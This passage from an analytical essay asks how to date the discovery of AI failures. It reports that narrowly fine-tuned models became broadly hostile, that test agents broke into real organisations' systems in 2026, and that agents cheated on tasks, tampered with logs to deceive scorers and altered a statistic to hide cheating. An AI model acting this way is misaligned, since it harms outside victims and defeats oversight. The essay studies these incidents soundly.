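Owain Evans, who supervised the project, described the survey when he announced the preprint. Researchers who did not know the results judged how surprising each outcome on a long list would be. The list mixed the team's actual results with other plausible ones. Evans said the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) reproduced his description on 26 February, so the team did not invent the survey later in response to peer reviewers.

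The design is sensible because the respondents, like Fischhoff's uninformed group, gave their judgements without knowing the outcome. Mixing the real results with others also made it harder to guess which ones the team had found, and let the team consult people without giving away an unpublished discovery.

Evans did not give the number of respondents, how the team chose them, or how they rated each item. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called it "a little survey". Without the ratings for the other outcomes, readers cannot tell how much more surprising respondents found the real ones. Respondents might have called most of the list surprising. The team also had an interest in the answer, since a surprising result attracts more attention.

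Later papers made the survey sound more formal. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) referred to the respondents as experts. A follow-up paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, called it "a pre-registered survey of experts", which would mean the team filed its plan before collecting answers. That may be true, but Evans's announcement did not mention preregistration. The team did preregister its second set of test questions, and someone may have confused those with the survey.

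The survey is therefore modest evidence that the result was not common knowledge among the researchers the team asked. It can't show that nobody had predicted or seen the failure, because one person's unpublished note would be enough to disprove that. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no earlier theoretical argument for it. The team made a similar claim, "to the best of our knowledge", in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Neither statement indicates how hard anyone had looked for a precedent.

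One sceptic, Colin Fraser, said on Twitter that he had predicted the result and was still surprised by it. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, he had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. That was correct, but it covers so many possible outcomes that he deserves little credit for predicting this one.

### Whether Qi's group had already found it

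Published work poses a stronger challenge to the 2025 date. *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* (Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, 2023) reported that a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken the training that makes chatbots refuse harmful requests. If emergent misalignment is simply a case of fine-tuning that damages safety, Qi's group reported the class more than a year before Betley's.

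In both findings, training a model on a small set of examples changes its behaviour well beyond those examples. One of *Nature*'s referees asked whether most fine-tuning attacks would then count as emergent misalignment. Betley's team replied that such attacks make a model comply with harmful requests, whereas their models gave harmful answers to people who had asked for nothing harmful.

Betley and colleagues had tested this difference by building what they call "jailbroken" models, using a fine-tuning attack that other researchers had already published.

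| Model | When the request is harmful | When the request is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Usually refuses | No misaligned answers to the eight questions |
| Jailbroken by fine-tuning | Complies | No comparable broad misalignment |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | Usually still refuses | Misaligned answers 20% of the time |

The jailbroken models became more willing to help with harmful requests, but the insecure-code model mostly did not. This suggests that emergent misalignment is not only a loss of safety training. The comparison covers only one published attack, so a different older method might have produced both effects without anyone noticing. The same distinction answers the referee who relied on Arditi's work, which also concerns refusals.

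Crediting Qi's group with discovering emergent misalignment would be relabelling in hindsight unless the group had claimed what distinguishes it from broader classes, which is harmful behaviour towards users who make harmless requests, on subjects far from the training data. Betley and colleagues cite Qi's paper for a different claim, that fine-tuning can make models comply with harmful requests. Betley's group therefore has priority for emergent misalignment, although Qi's group has priority for the broad class of fine-tuning that weakens safety.

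The date of discovery depends heavily on how the definition is worded. An early version of the *Nature* manuscript said that a few adversarial examples could compromise "safety" in a fine-tuning attack. A referee pointed out that emergent misalignment compromises safety too, and the team dropped the phrase. Someone using the looser wording could reasonably have dated the class to 2023.

### What later work suggests about its origins

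Follow-up research has weakened the case that the failure is damaged safety training. Betley's team produced it in a base model, which had received no such training. This evidence is imperfect because the model answered everything with code, so the team had to put its questions inside a programming task that resembled the fine-tuning data. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem by using chat models the company had trained for helpfulness but not for safety, and these also became misaligned.

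Wang's group also examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Fine-tuning on tasks such as insecure code strengthened a feature the group called a "toxic persona", which then became active on unrelated requests. This suggests that the model already had a representation of a malicious character, perhaps from its original training text, and that fine-tuning made it more prominent.

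Two later papers fit this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a model can learn to misbehave only on the training task, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

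If so, models may have been susceptible for some time before February 2025. Betley's team found very little misalignment in GPT-3.5, a model from the period of Qi's paper, so researchers who had tried insecure code then might have seen nothing. But Turner's group produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, by training them on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Those small models were newer than GPT-3.5, so it is uncertain whether anyone could have found the failure in 2023. These results do not change the recognition date, because models can be susceptible to a failure before anyone discovers it.

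*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) could change the definition, because it extends the name to models whose internal activity researchers have altered directly, without fine-tuning. If the class comes to include any narrow intervention with broad harmful effects, older steering experiments may become candidates for the first instance. They would count as the discovery only if the researchers who ran them had noticed the general failure.

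### How far recorded expectations protect a date

A survey like Evans's protects a discovery date mainly against the claim that everybody already knew. For that purpose it should be more detailed than his, and include the wording and ratings of every item, the number and background of the respondents, and a date the finders could not alter. Probabilities would be better than ratings of surprise, because two people can both call a result surprising when one gave it a 20% chance and the other 1%. Respondents could also name any earlier work the listed outcomes reminded them of. They would then choose precedents before they knew which outcome was real, when Fischhoff's results suggest their judgement of relevance is most useful.

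The record should describe the failure class as well as its most striking instances. Researchers might be astonished that a model trained on insecure code praises Hitler, yet expect it to give somewhat worse advice in general. If the survey covers only the praise of Hitler, their surprise is weak evidence about whether they anticipated the broader failure.

If an older document describes the same failure, the discovery date should move back, even if a survey found that the later result surprised researchers. On the broad definition of adversarial examples, the 2004 spam papers would still predate the work of Szegedy's group, no matter how many image researchers were astonished in 2013. Nor would a survey showing that most researchers expected a failure prove that it had already been discovered, since Cotra expected sycophancy before anyone had measured it.

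The method also requires the finder to recognise that a result is important and be able to delay publishing it. Betley's team could do that, but the user who complained about Sydney on Microsoft's forum could not. A company that finds a failure in its own product could survey its staff before telling them about it, although lawyers may advise against creating a record of what staff expected. When users find a failure first, the nearest substitute is a forecast that researchers wrote earlier for another purpose, but it will rarely describe the failure precisely enough to show who expected it.

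## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026: logs, victims and late disclosure

Betley's team knew what it had found and chose when to announce it. By contrast, when AI agents from several developers entered other organisations' computer systems without permission in the spring and summer of 2026, nobody noticed for weeks or months in most known cases. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using software such as a web browser. Most of these agents were taking hacking tests with fictional targets when they reached real organisations' systems.

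The failure class here is an AI agent acting on a computer system without the owner's permission when no person intended it to. It excludes misuse, such as a criminal directing an agent to attack a company. The developers had logged the agents' actions, so investigators could later date an instance much more exactly than anyone can date Preamble's discovery of prompt injection, in one case to within about an hour.

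### Four episodes

The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described that attack in a technical report on 26 August. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models, and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports three by Google's Gemini. The Claude and Gemini break-ins happened during tests run by Irregular, a security firm that several developers use. The remaining victim was a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

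| Episode (all dates 2026) | Occurrence | First to notice | Developer knew | Public knew | Delay from occurrence | Delay from developer's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July (attack); 21 July (source) | 5 days; 10 days for the source | 1 day |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 19 June in Australia | OpenAI, in old logs | By 12 August | 24 September | 97 days | At least 43 days |
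| Anthropic's three cases | From April | Anthropic, in old logs | 24 July | 30 July | 91–120 days for the earliest | 6 days |
| Google's three cases | May | Irregular, apparently | Late July | 18 September | 110–140 days | 7 to 8 weeks |

OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 83 days after the Medicare break-in, whether the dates are counted in Australia or the United States. Press reports, such as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, often give 84 days, which comes from subtracting the American date of the break-in from the Australian date of the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. According to these documents, the break-in happened at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when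 it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, which was 9 September in California.

The public learned of the break-in 97 days after it happened, and the government, rather than OpenAI, was largely responsible for the last 14 days of that delay. OpenAI's security team had a written record of the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 29 days to tell the agency. It sent the email to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email on 11 September and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, but the Prime Minister's office did not hear of it until 19 September. On 18 September, the agency's security chief had written that he would seek OpenAI's agreement that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent.

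At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but conceded that it should have made contact much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

Google had told the three affected businesses and federal authorities about the break-ins, but it confirmed them publicly only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google had decided not to announce the break-ins because they caused no damage. If the *Journal* had not asked, Google's row in the table might have no public date.

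### Tracing the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. On 16 July it publicly blamed an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know who was behind the intrusion and had gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, but nobody connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its attacker took them, and it had also come across OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. The attribution therefore rests on matching records from two companies,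 which are much stronger evidence than one company's word.

In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally and that Hugging Face's team had detected and stopped it. Both statements can be true, because Hugging Face found the attack and OpenAI found where it came from.

Until OpenAI made that connection, nobody could say which failure class the attack belonged to, if any. A reader of the 16 July announcement could reasonably have supposed that a criminal had sent the agent. The attack's public report date is 16 July, but its public report date as an unintended attack by a developer's own agents is 21 July. If nobody had traced the attack, it would have been recorded as an unsolved crime and left out of a list of AI failures.

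The dates of the attack also took time to settle. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face* (2026) noted that neither company had given an exact date as of 24 July. Hugging Face's 27 July reconstruction describes four and a half days of activity, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, whereas OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's main systems to 11–13 July. The two companies may have been measuring different periods, since OpenAI's report describes agents making preparations from at least 10 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that Hugging Face later corrected the duration and a mistaken attribution to a third party.

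### Searching old logs

Anthropic began reviewing its old test transcripts on 23 July, in response to OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. By the next day it had identified all three break-ins. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

In some of these runs, the model had identified the target as a real system in its written reasoning, so the transcript contained a correct description of the event before anyone read it. This doesn't change the observation date, but it makes the delay harder to excuse on the grounds that the evidence was obscure.

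Log searches can miss cases too. Anthropic's first search, which it ran with AI agents, missed a fourth break-in that the company disclosed on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more. April is the earliest date among the three cases in the first announcement, but it is not a reliable date for when Claude models first did this, because the first search missed a case.

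OpenAI found the Medicare case in a similar review, begun after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The review covered billions of runs. By October it was costing more than $500,000 a day, and OpenAI had told over 100 organisations about incidents. Only a few of these incidents have public dates, so the table is a small sample even of those OpenAI knows about, and probably not a typical one. It favours cases that a victim noticed, a government announced or a newspaper pursued.

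Organisations other than the developers also looked for unauthorised actions. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, scanned its own tests and reported on 31 August that it had no evidence so far of agents hacking outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that it had found unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during its testing.

Nearly all these searches began because Hugging Face noticed its attacker. Had it not, all the instances might still be undiscovered. On 24 July, Anthropic found instances dating from April onwards, and by 12 August OpenAI had found the one from June. The April instance has a longer delay because it happened earlier, and nothing suggests that it was harder to find. The delays are therefore weak evidence of how long such failures take to surface when no famous case has sent people looking.

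### When anyone first found the class

The logs show that the first break-in happened no later than April 2026, when Anthropic's earliest published cases occurred. They don't show when anyone understood that agents in general might do this.

OpenAI had noticed related behaviour well before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others and found instances of internet access that OpenAI did not allow. On 27 June responders traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they shut down an internal system after discovering that agents had taken control of it. The tests resumed on 7 July.

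If the class is agents breaking the limits their developer has set, OpenAI had observed it by about 26 May, 56 days before it told the public. If the class requires an outside victim, OpenAI's date of discovery is 20 July. In its report, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but says the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. That may well be true of the leaders, but it doesn't show how the team that saw the messages in May interpreted them. As with the GPT-4o testers, it would help to know how many similar alerts turned out to be insignificant.

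The broad class is older still, and its history is public. A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its tests. OpenAI's September 2024 system card for its o1 models described a faulty hacking exercise in which the model got the answer through a part of the testing system it was not supposed to use. In May 2026, METR published a report on agents' behaviour in February and March. According to a machine-written summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the report analysed 44 incidents of misalignment, about 25 of them deceptive, and found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on the longest tasks. The summary also mentions an Anthropic system card describing an agent that altered a statistic to make a cheated solution look plausible.

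These reports support a general claim that agents will cheat and overstep limits to finish a task. They do not show an agent entering a stranger's system, which distinguishes the narrower class. The older reports, like the spam papers of 2004, therefore have priority only for the broad class.

The published evidence suggests that the narrower class was first discovered between 20 and 24 July 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI recognised that its own agents had probably attacked another company. On 23 July, Anthropic decided to look for the same behaviour in Claude, which shows that it thought the failure might not be limited to OpenAI, and by the next day it had found cases that proved this. Someone may have understood this earlier and kept it private. Irregular had been running the tests in which several developers' models took unauthorised actions, but nothing published suggests that it knew before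 July.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the attack on Hugging Face "possibly the first of its kind". OpenAI's report calls it the first known case of an "automated agent collective" acting offensively without authorisation. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the Medicare break-in could be the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent. Almost any event is a first if the claim has enough qualifiers, and the most important one here is "known". Google's break-ins in May, and another that month by OpenAI's agents at the software service RubyGems, came before the attack on Hugging Face but became public after it, so Delangue was right to say "possibly".

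The developers have also disagreed about what to call these events. On 30 July Anthropic described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which concerns the model's own aims and conduct. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said the cases reflected two alignment issues as well as poor operational security. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google did not regard its cases as misalignment, because Gemini stopped once it realised the companies were real. If the class is defined as "misaligned agents break into real systems", Google would exclude its own cases, and Anthropic would have added its own about a month after publishing them. More log entries could not settle the disagreement, because the parties roughly agree on what happened and differ on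 what kind of failure it was.

### What outside reviews can check

Most of these dates come from the companies whose agents did the damage, so outside reviews are valuable. The main one so far is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators, including Ajeya Cotra, who had predicted sycophancy in 2021, work at METR, and the third works at Redwood Research. Both are AI safety organisations. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published a 91-page report on 26 August, stating that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted.

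Their findings are a real check on OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved, but a much weaker check on when OpenAI knew. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and a post about the findings by Greenblatt (2026). Redwood's copy of the report lists a longer period, starting on 26 June. Neither period includes the sighting in May, so OpenAI's own statement is still the only public evidence for that date. Greenblatt also mentions that agents tried to tamper with logs to deceive the program that scored their tests, which gives a reviewer reason to compare logs from separate systems before trusting an exact time.

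Six days is also short, since METR itself estimates that a full investigation that covers causes in a model's training could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Reviewers usually depend on the developer's goodwill for access. "You have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

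*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is narrower still, because it is based solely on a report that Anthropic wrote. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Still, reviewers who see only the developer's report can test its reasoning but have no way to find an earlier incident that it leaves out.

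METR's separate investigation of the Claude break-ins has better terms. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. Members of Congress had already asked the company for a complete timeline and METR's full findings in a letter published on the website of Rep. Casar's office. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic also gave six METR employees access to its internal systems and allowed METR to publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. With this access, reviewers could look for earlier break-ins and for messages showing whether anyone at Anthropic had noticed one before 23 July.

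## How often the same flaw is found twice: software bugs and the reversal curse

None of the six AI cases shows how many other people had found the same failure and kept it to themselves. Preamble's emails about prompt injection are known only because Preamble published them, and Google confirmed its agents' break-ins only after a newspaper asked. Security researchers have the same problem with software, but they have measured part of what is hidden. One team got access to a private collection of flaws, and others counted the duplicate reports that developers receive before they release a fix.

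These studies are about vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that let an outsider misuse the computer running it. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

### A collection of secret flaws

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report by Ablon and Bogart (2017) for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studies 207 exploits that a private research group accumulated between 2002 and 2016. They call the group BUSBY to protect its anonymity. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its collection probably resembles an intelligence agency's.

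The researchers needed two dates for each vulnerability. The "birth" was the day BUSBY found it and judged it worth exploiting, which they usually took from the group's code logs. The "death" was the day an outsider made it public. Analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes per vulnerability looking for that date by searching online for distinctive pieces of the code. They counted a vulnerability as dead even if someone had posted it on a mailing list as an ordinary error without realising it was a security problem, so some of the death dates are observation dates rather than recognition dates.

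By March 2016, outsiders had made 75 of the vulnerabilities public, and BUSBY had disclosed another eight. Sixty-six were still secret in software its makers maintained. The others were in abandoned products, had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, or were of uncertain status.

Ablon and Bogart estimated the lifetimes with the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when a study ends before every patient has died. Each time a vulnerability becomes public, the method calculates the fraction of those still under observation that remain secret, then multiplies these fractions together. Averaging the lifetimes of the 75 would have given too low a figure because it would have left out the vulnerabilities that had stayed secret.

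Suppose there are ten vulnerabilities and one becomes public at one year, so the estimated chance of staying secret for more than a year is 9/10. Two others are only eighteen months old when the study ends, so they drop out of the calculation at that age. One of the remaining seven becomes public at two years. The estimated chance of staying secret for more than two years is then 9/10 × 6/7, or about 77%.

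Ablon and Bogart could apply this method to 127 exploits with usable dates. Half had become public within 5.07 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.71 to 7.55 years. A quarter had become public within 1.51 years, and a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years. The widely quoted average of 6.9 years is less reliable than the median because many vulnerabilities were still secret when the study ended, so they had to assume a mathematical shape for the rest of the curve.

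These years run from BUSBY's discovery to the public report. They show how long knowledge of a flaw can stay private, but not how long it takes to find a flaw after a program is released.

The study also estimated how often outsiders found vulnerabilities BUSBY already had. Ablon explains in slides with the same title that the researchers let the collection grow for a fixed period, counted the vulnerabilities that had become public, removed them, and repeated the process. The median share that had become public was 5.76% with yearly checks and 0.87% with checks every 90 days. When they treated all 14 years as one period, the share was 40%.

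The yearly figure of 5.76% is lower than the average life of 6.9 years would suggest. At a constant risk, that average means about 13% of vulnerabilities should become public each year. One reason for the gap is that a yearly check includes vulnerabilities BUSBY found only weeks before, which outsiders have had little time to find. The 5.76% is also a median of yearly results that varied widely, so a few years with high rates barely affect it.

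A more serious limitation is that Ablon and Bogart could see only public disclosures. Clary (2017) pointed out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that critics of government secrecy worry about other spies finding the same vulnerability, and that spies do not announce their finds. The study would count a vulnerability as secret even if three agencies had found it. The 5.76% figure is therefore probably too low as an estimate of how often anyone else finds the same flaw, although nobody knows by how much. The sample was also small, and it excluded 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share.

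BUSBY had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, so at least one other party knew about those vulnerabilities. Seven of them became public, after an average of just under a year and a half. Vulnerabilities known to more than one party may become public sooner, but seven cases are too few to establish this.

### Counting duplicate reports

A developer usually needs weeks or months to release a fix for a reported vulnerability. If a second person reports it in that time, the developer's records may show both reports. In 2005, Ozment used such records in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* to test a claim that rediscovery was too rare to matter.

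Ozment reviewed Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which credited outside finders for 182 vulnerabilities. He confirmed from public reports or emails that 14 of these (7.69%) had two or three independent finders. In one case the two reports reached Microsoft about two years apart. He thought the true rate was higher, since Microsoft did not necessarily credit every finder.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) applied the same idea to more software. Its first version covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and found that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. Herr and Schneier summarised that version in July in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (2017). The October revision covered 2,679 vulnerabilities, of which 340, or 12.7%, had a duplicate. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser, 14.0% for the Firefox browser, 21.9% for the Android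 operating system and 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library.

The revision was necessary because Herr and colleagues had trusted the label "duplicate" in Chrome's bug database. Google's automatic testing system, ClusterFuzz, feeds junk data to the browser until it crashes and then files a report. Some of the "duplicates" were ClusterFuzz reporting the same bug twice, and others came from one person who had sent several reports, so neither kind was a rediscovery. The researchers checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and kept only those from two different parties. They still counted a bug that both ClusterFuzz and an outsider had found, which is reasonable because an attacker could run similar software.

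The records can also omit real duplicates. Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL vulnerability, is one of the best-known cases of parallel discovery. In 2014 a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other, after it had been in the code for years. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so the study's two OpenSSL duplicates do not include Heartbleed. For the rest of OpenSSL's records, Herr and colleagues took "and" between two names to mean that the finders had worked together, and "&" to mean that they had worked independently.

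For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the duplicates arrived within a month of the original report. This is weaker evidence of quick rediscovery than it seems, because few people have a reason to report a bug again after a fix is public, so later rediscoveries mostly go unrecorded.

| Study | What the researchers started with | What counted as a second find | Time allowed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
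| Ozment | 182 Microsoft vulnerabilities with credited finders | A credited report, confirmed as independent | Until the fix | 7.69% |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity | A report from a different party | Until the fix | 12.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | A private collection of 207 exploits | Public disclosure by an outsider | One year | 5.76% |

Herr and colleagues thought RAND's rate was too low, especially its figure of under 1% for 90 days. In their own data, the rate had reached 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android by three months. Most of the gap probably comes from who was searching. Both finders in their data were people who report bugs to developers, often for a reward and with similar tools, and people who search the same place in the same way find the same bugs more often. BUSBY's specialists were looking for vulnerabilities they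 could exploit, and RAND compared their finds with what became public.

How easy a bug is to find also affects how often it is rediscovered. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that duplicates made up 16.9% of its most severe category but more than 25% of the next two. A single rediscovery rate for software therefore means little, and one for AI failures would mean even less. Still, all three rates are above the 2 to 3% that Clancy found for academic projects and protein structures. The duplicate reports are the better guide for a fault in a public chatbot, because many people are searching in similar ways. RAND's collection is closer to the case of a skilled tester who keeps a finding private.

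### Whether AI tools make duplicates routine

These studies predate the use of language models to search for vulnerabilities. Stanley helps handle vulnerability reports for OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud services. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, sent to a security mailing list on 28 April 2026, Stanley (2026) complained about a seemingly endless flood of reports from people using such models. Projects like OpenStack usually place a vulnerability under embargo, which means keeping it secret until a fix is ready. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could trivially find anything a language model had found, which would make an embargo pointless.

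Several open-source maintainers agreed. Tarreau (2026) replied that he was increasingly making the same assumption. Lang (2026), who works on encryption at Red Hat, said that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issues within the embargo period. Greg KH (2026) said the Linux kernel was getting duplicate reports within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026) estimated that Samba, a file-sharing program, received more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs.

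The main dissent came from ROI AI (2026), a company writing from its sales address. It said it had seen "little evidence" of duplicates and argued that any duplicates would help maintainers decide what to fix first. In a later message, it added that it had reported a dozen issues to OpenStack and that Stanley had not called any of them invalid or duplicate.

That experience deserves some weight, because if a third of valid bugs had duplicates, the chance of finding none in twelve reports would be (2/3)¹², or less than 1%. At the 12.7% rate from 2017, it would be about 20%. But OpenStack may differ from Samba, and an overworked maintainer may not have checked whether a report was a duplicate. A single reporter also can't see what others have sent, as maintainers can.

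The maintainers have the better evidence, though they have a reason to want fewer embargoes, which make more work for them. Their messages make it likely that parallel discovery has become common in some large projects. The messages don't show how common it is elsewhere, because Bagnall's figure of a third is a rough estimate and the others gave no rate.

Even a careful count of duplicates would miss people who find a flaw and don't report it. Bachmeyer (2026) argued that maintainers cannot know who else has used the same tool and not told them, so they should refuse embargoes that delay a fix. In response to the wider argument, Bagnall said that language models also make it easier to build an attack from a published fix, which is a reason to release fixes for all affected systems at the same time.

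The argument probably applies to AI failures too. If two people ask similar models to find faults in the same chatbot, they may well get similar lists. The overlap would then be weaker evidence that a fault is easy for people to find, because both discoveries would be partly due to the models.

### Three papers on the reversal curse

AI research has few records of duplicate discoveries, but in 2023 three groups published closely related results on the reversal curse within seven weeks. In the reversal curse, a language model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A".

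*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, by Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic, appeared first, on 7 August. An influence function estimates how much a model's output would change if a particular text had more weight in its training. The group looked for texts that made a model more likely to complete a sentence such as "The first President of the United States was" with George Washington's name. Texts that mentioned the office before the name had a strong influence, but texts with the reverse order had almost none. The group called this a surprising limitation.

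On 21 September Lukas Berglund and colleagues, including Owain Evans, who later supervised the work on emergent misalignment, published *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented people. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time but almost never gave the correct description from the name.

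"The Reversal Curse" also reports a test of GPT-4 on real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This test is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each fact appeared in each order in GPT-4's training text. The failure concerned facts a model had learned in training, and if the prompt contained "A is B", models could usually work out the reverse.

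Four days later, on 25 September, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li published *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2, Knowledge Manipulation*. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The models could give a person's details from the name, but could almost never give the name from the details unless the details came first in the training text. They called the second task "inverse search".

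Berglund's group described Grosse's work as contemporary and as complementary evidence for the curse. Grosse's paper came too early to discuss the other two. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), which Allen-Zhu co-wrote, describes Allen-Zhu and Li's work as concurrent with Berglund's paper and credits Berglund's paper with the name. The rivals' agreement is good evidence that they worked independently, as it was for the parallel discovery of adversarial examples in 2013. The four-day gap was also too short to copy experiments of this size, though one group could have heard about the other's work earlier.

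Grosse's group has priority for the underlying asymmetry, and Berglund's for the failure as people now define it. Grosse's group made a general claim, with evidence, that models learn facts in one direction, but it measured the influence of training texts, not whether models gave wrong answers to reversed questions.

These three papers do not give a rate of rediscovery, because nobody has counted the failures that only one group found in 2023. The lists of multiples that Clancy criticised do not give a rate either.

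### Estimating what nobody has found

If two groups had searched the same system and both kept full lists of the failures they found, the overlap between the lists could be used to estimate how many failures the system has. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing some fish and then checking how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose one team finds *n*₁ = 20 failures in a chatbot, another finds *n*₂ = 15, and *m* = 6 are on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 15, or 40%. If those 15 are a fair sample of all the failures, the first team found about 40% of the total as well. Its 20 finds are 40% of 50, so the chatbot has about 50 failures. In general, the estimate is

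*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50.

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different failures, which leaves about 21 that neither has found. The estimated total of 50 is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With five shared failures instead of six it would be 60, and with seven it would be about 43.

The method assumes that every failure is equally easy to find, which is almost certainly false. For example, the chatbot might really have 100 failures, 20 easy to find and 80 hard. If the first team finds 12 easy and 8 hard ones, and the second independently finds 9 easy and 6 hard ones, they should share about 12 × 9 / 20 = 5.4 easy failures and 8 × 6 / 80 = 0.6 hard ones. The total is six, so the formula again gives 50, half the true number. The estimate is too low because both teams tend to find the same easy failures, which makes the list look more complete than it is.

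The teams must also search independently. If they use the same AI tool, they will find more of the same failures and the estimate will be too low. If they divide the work, with one testing medical advice and the other computer code, they will find fewer of the same failures and the estimate will be too high. Publication can make the estimate too high or too low, because the second team may skip what the first has reported or search for more of the same, as Anthropic did in July 2026 after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Ozment listed similar tools and the announcement of a new kind of vulnerability among the reasons for rediscovery.

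Finally, the set of failures must stay the same while both teams search. Developers update chatbots often, so the second team may be testing a system that has lost some failures and gained others.

For the same reasons, RAND's low overlap is hard to interpret on its own. Ablon and Bogart note that it could mean software contains a great many vulnerabilities, or that the ones BUSBY found were very hard to find.

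### When two finds are the same

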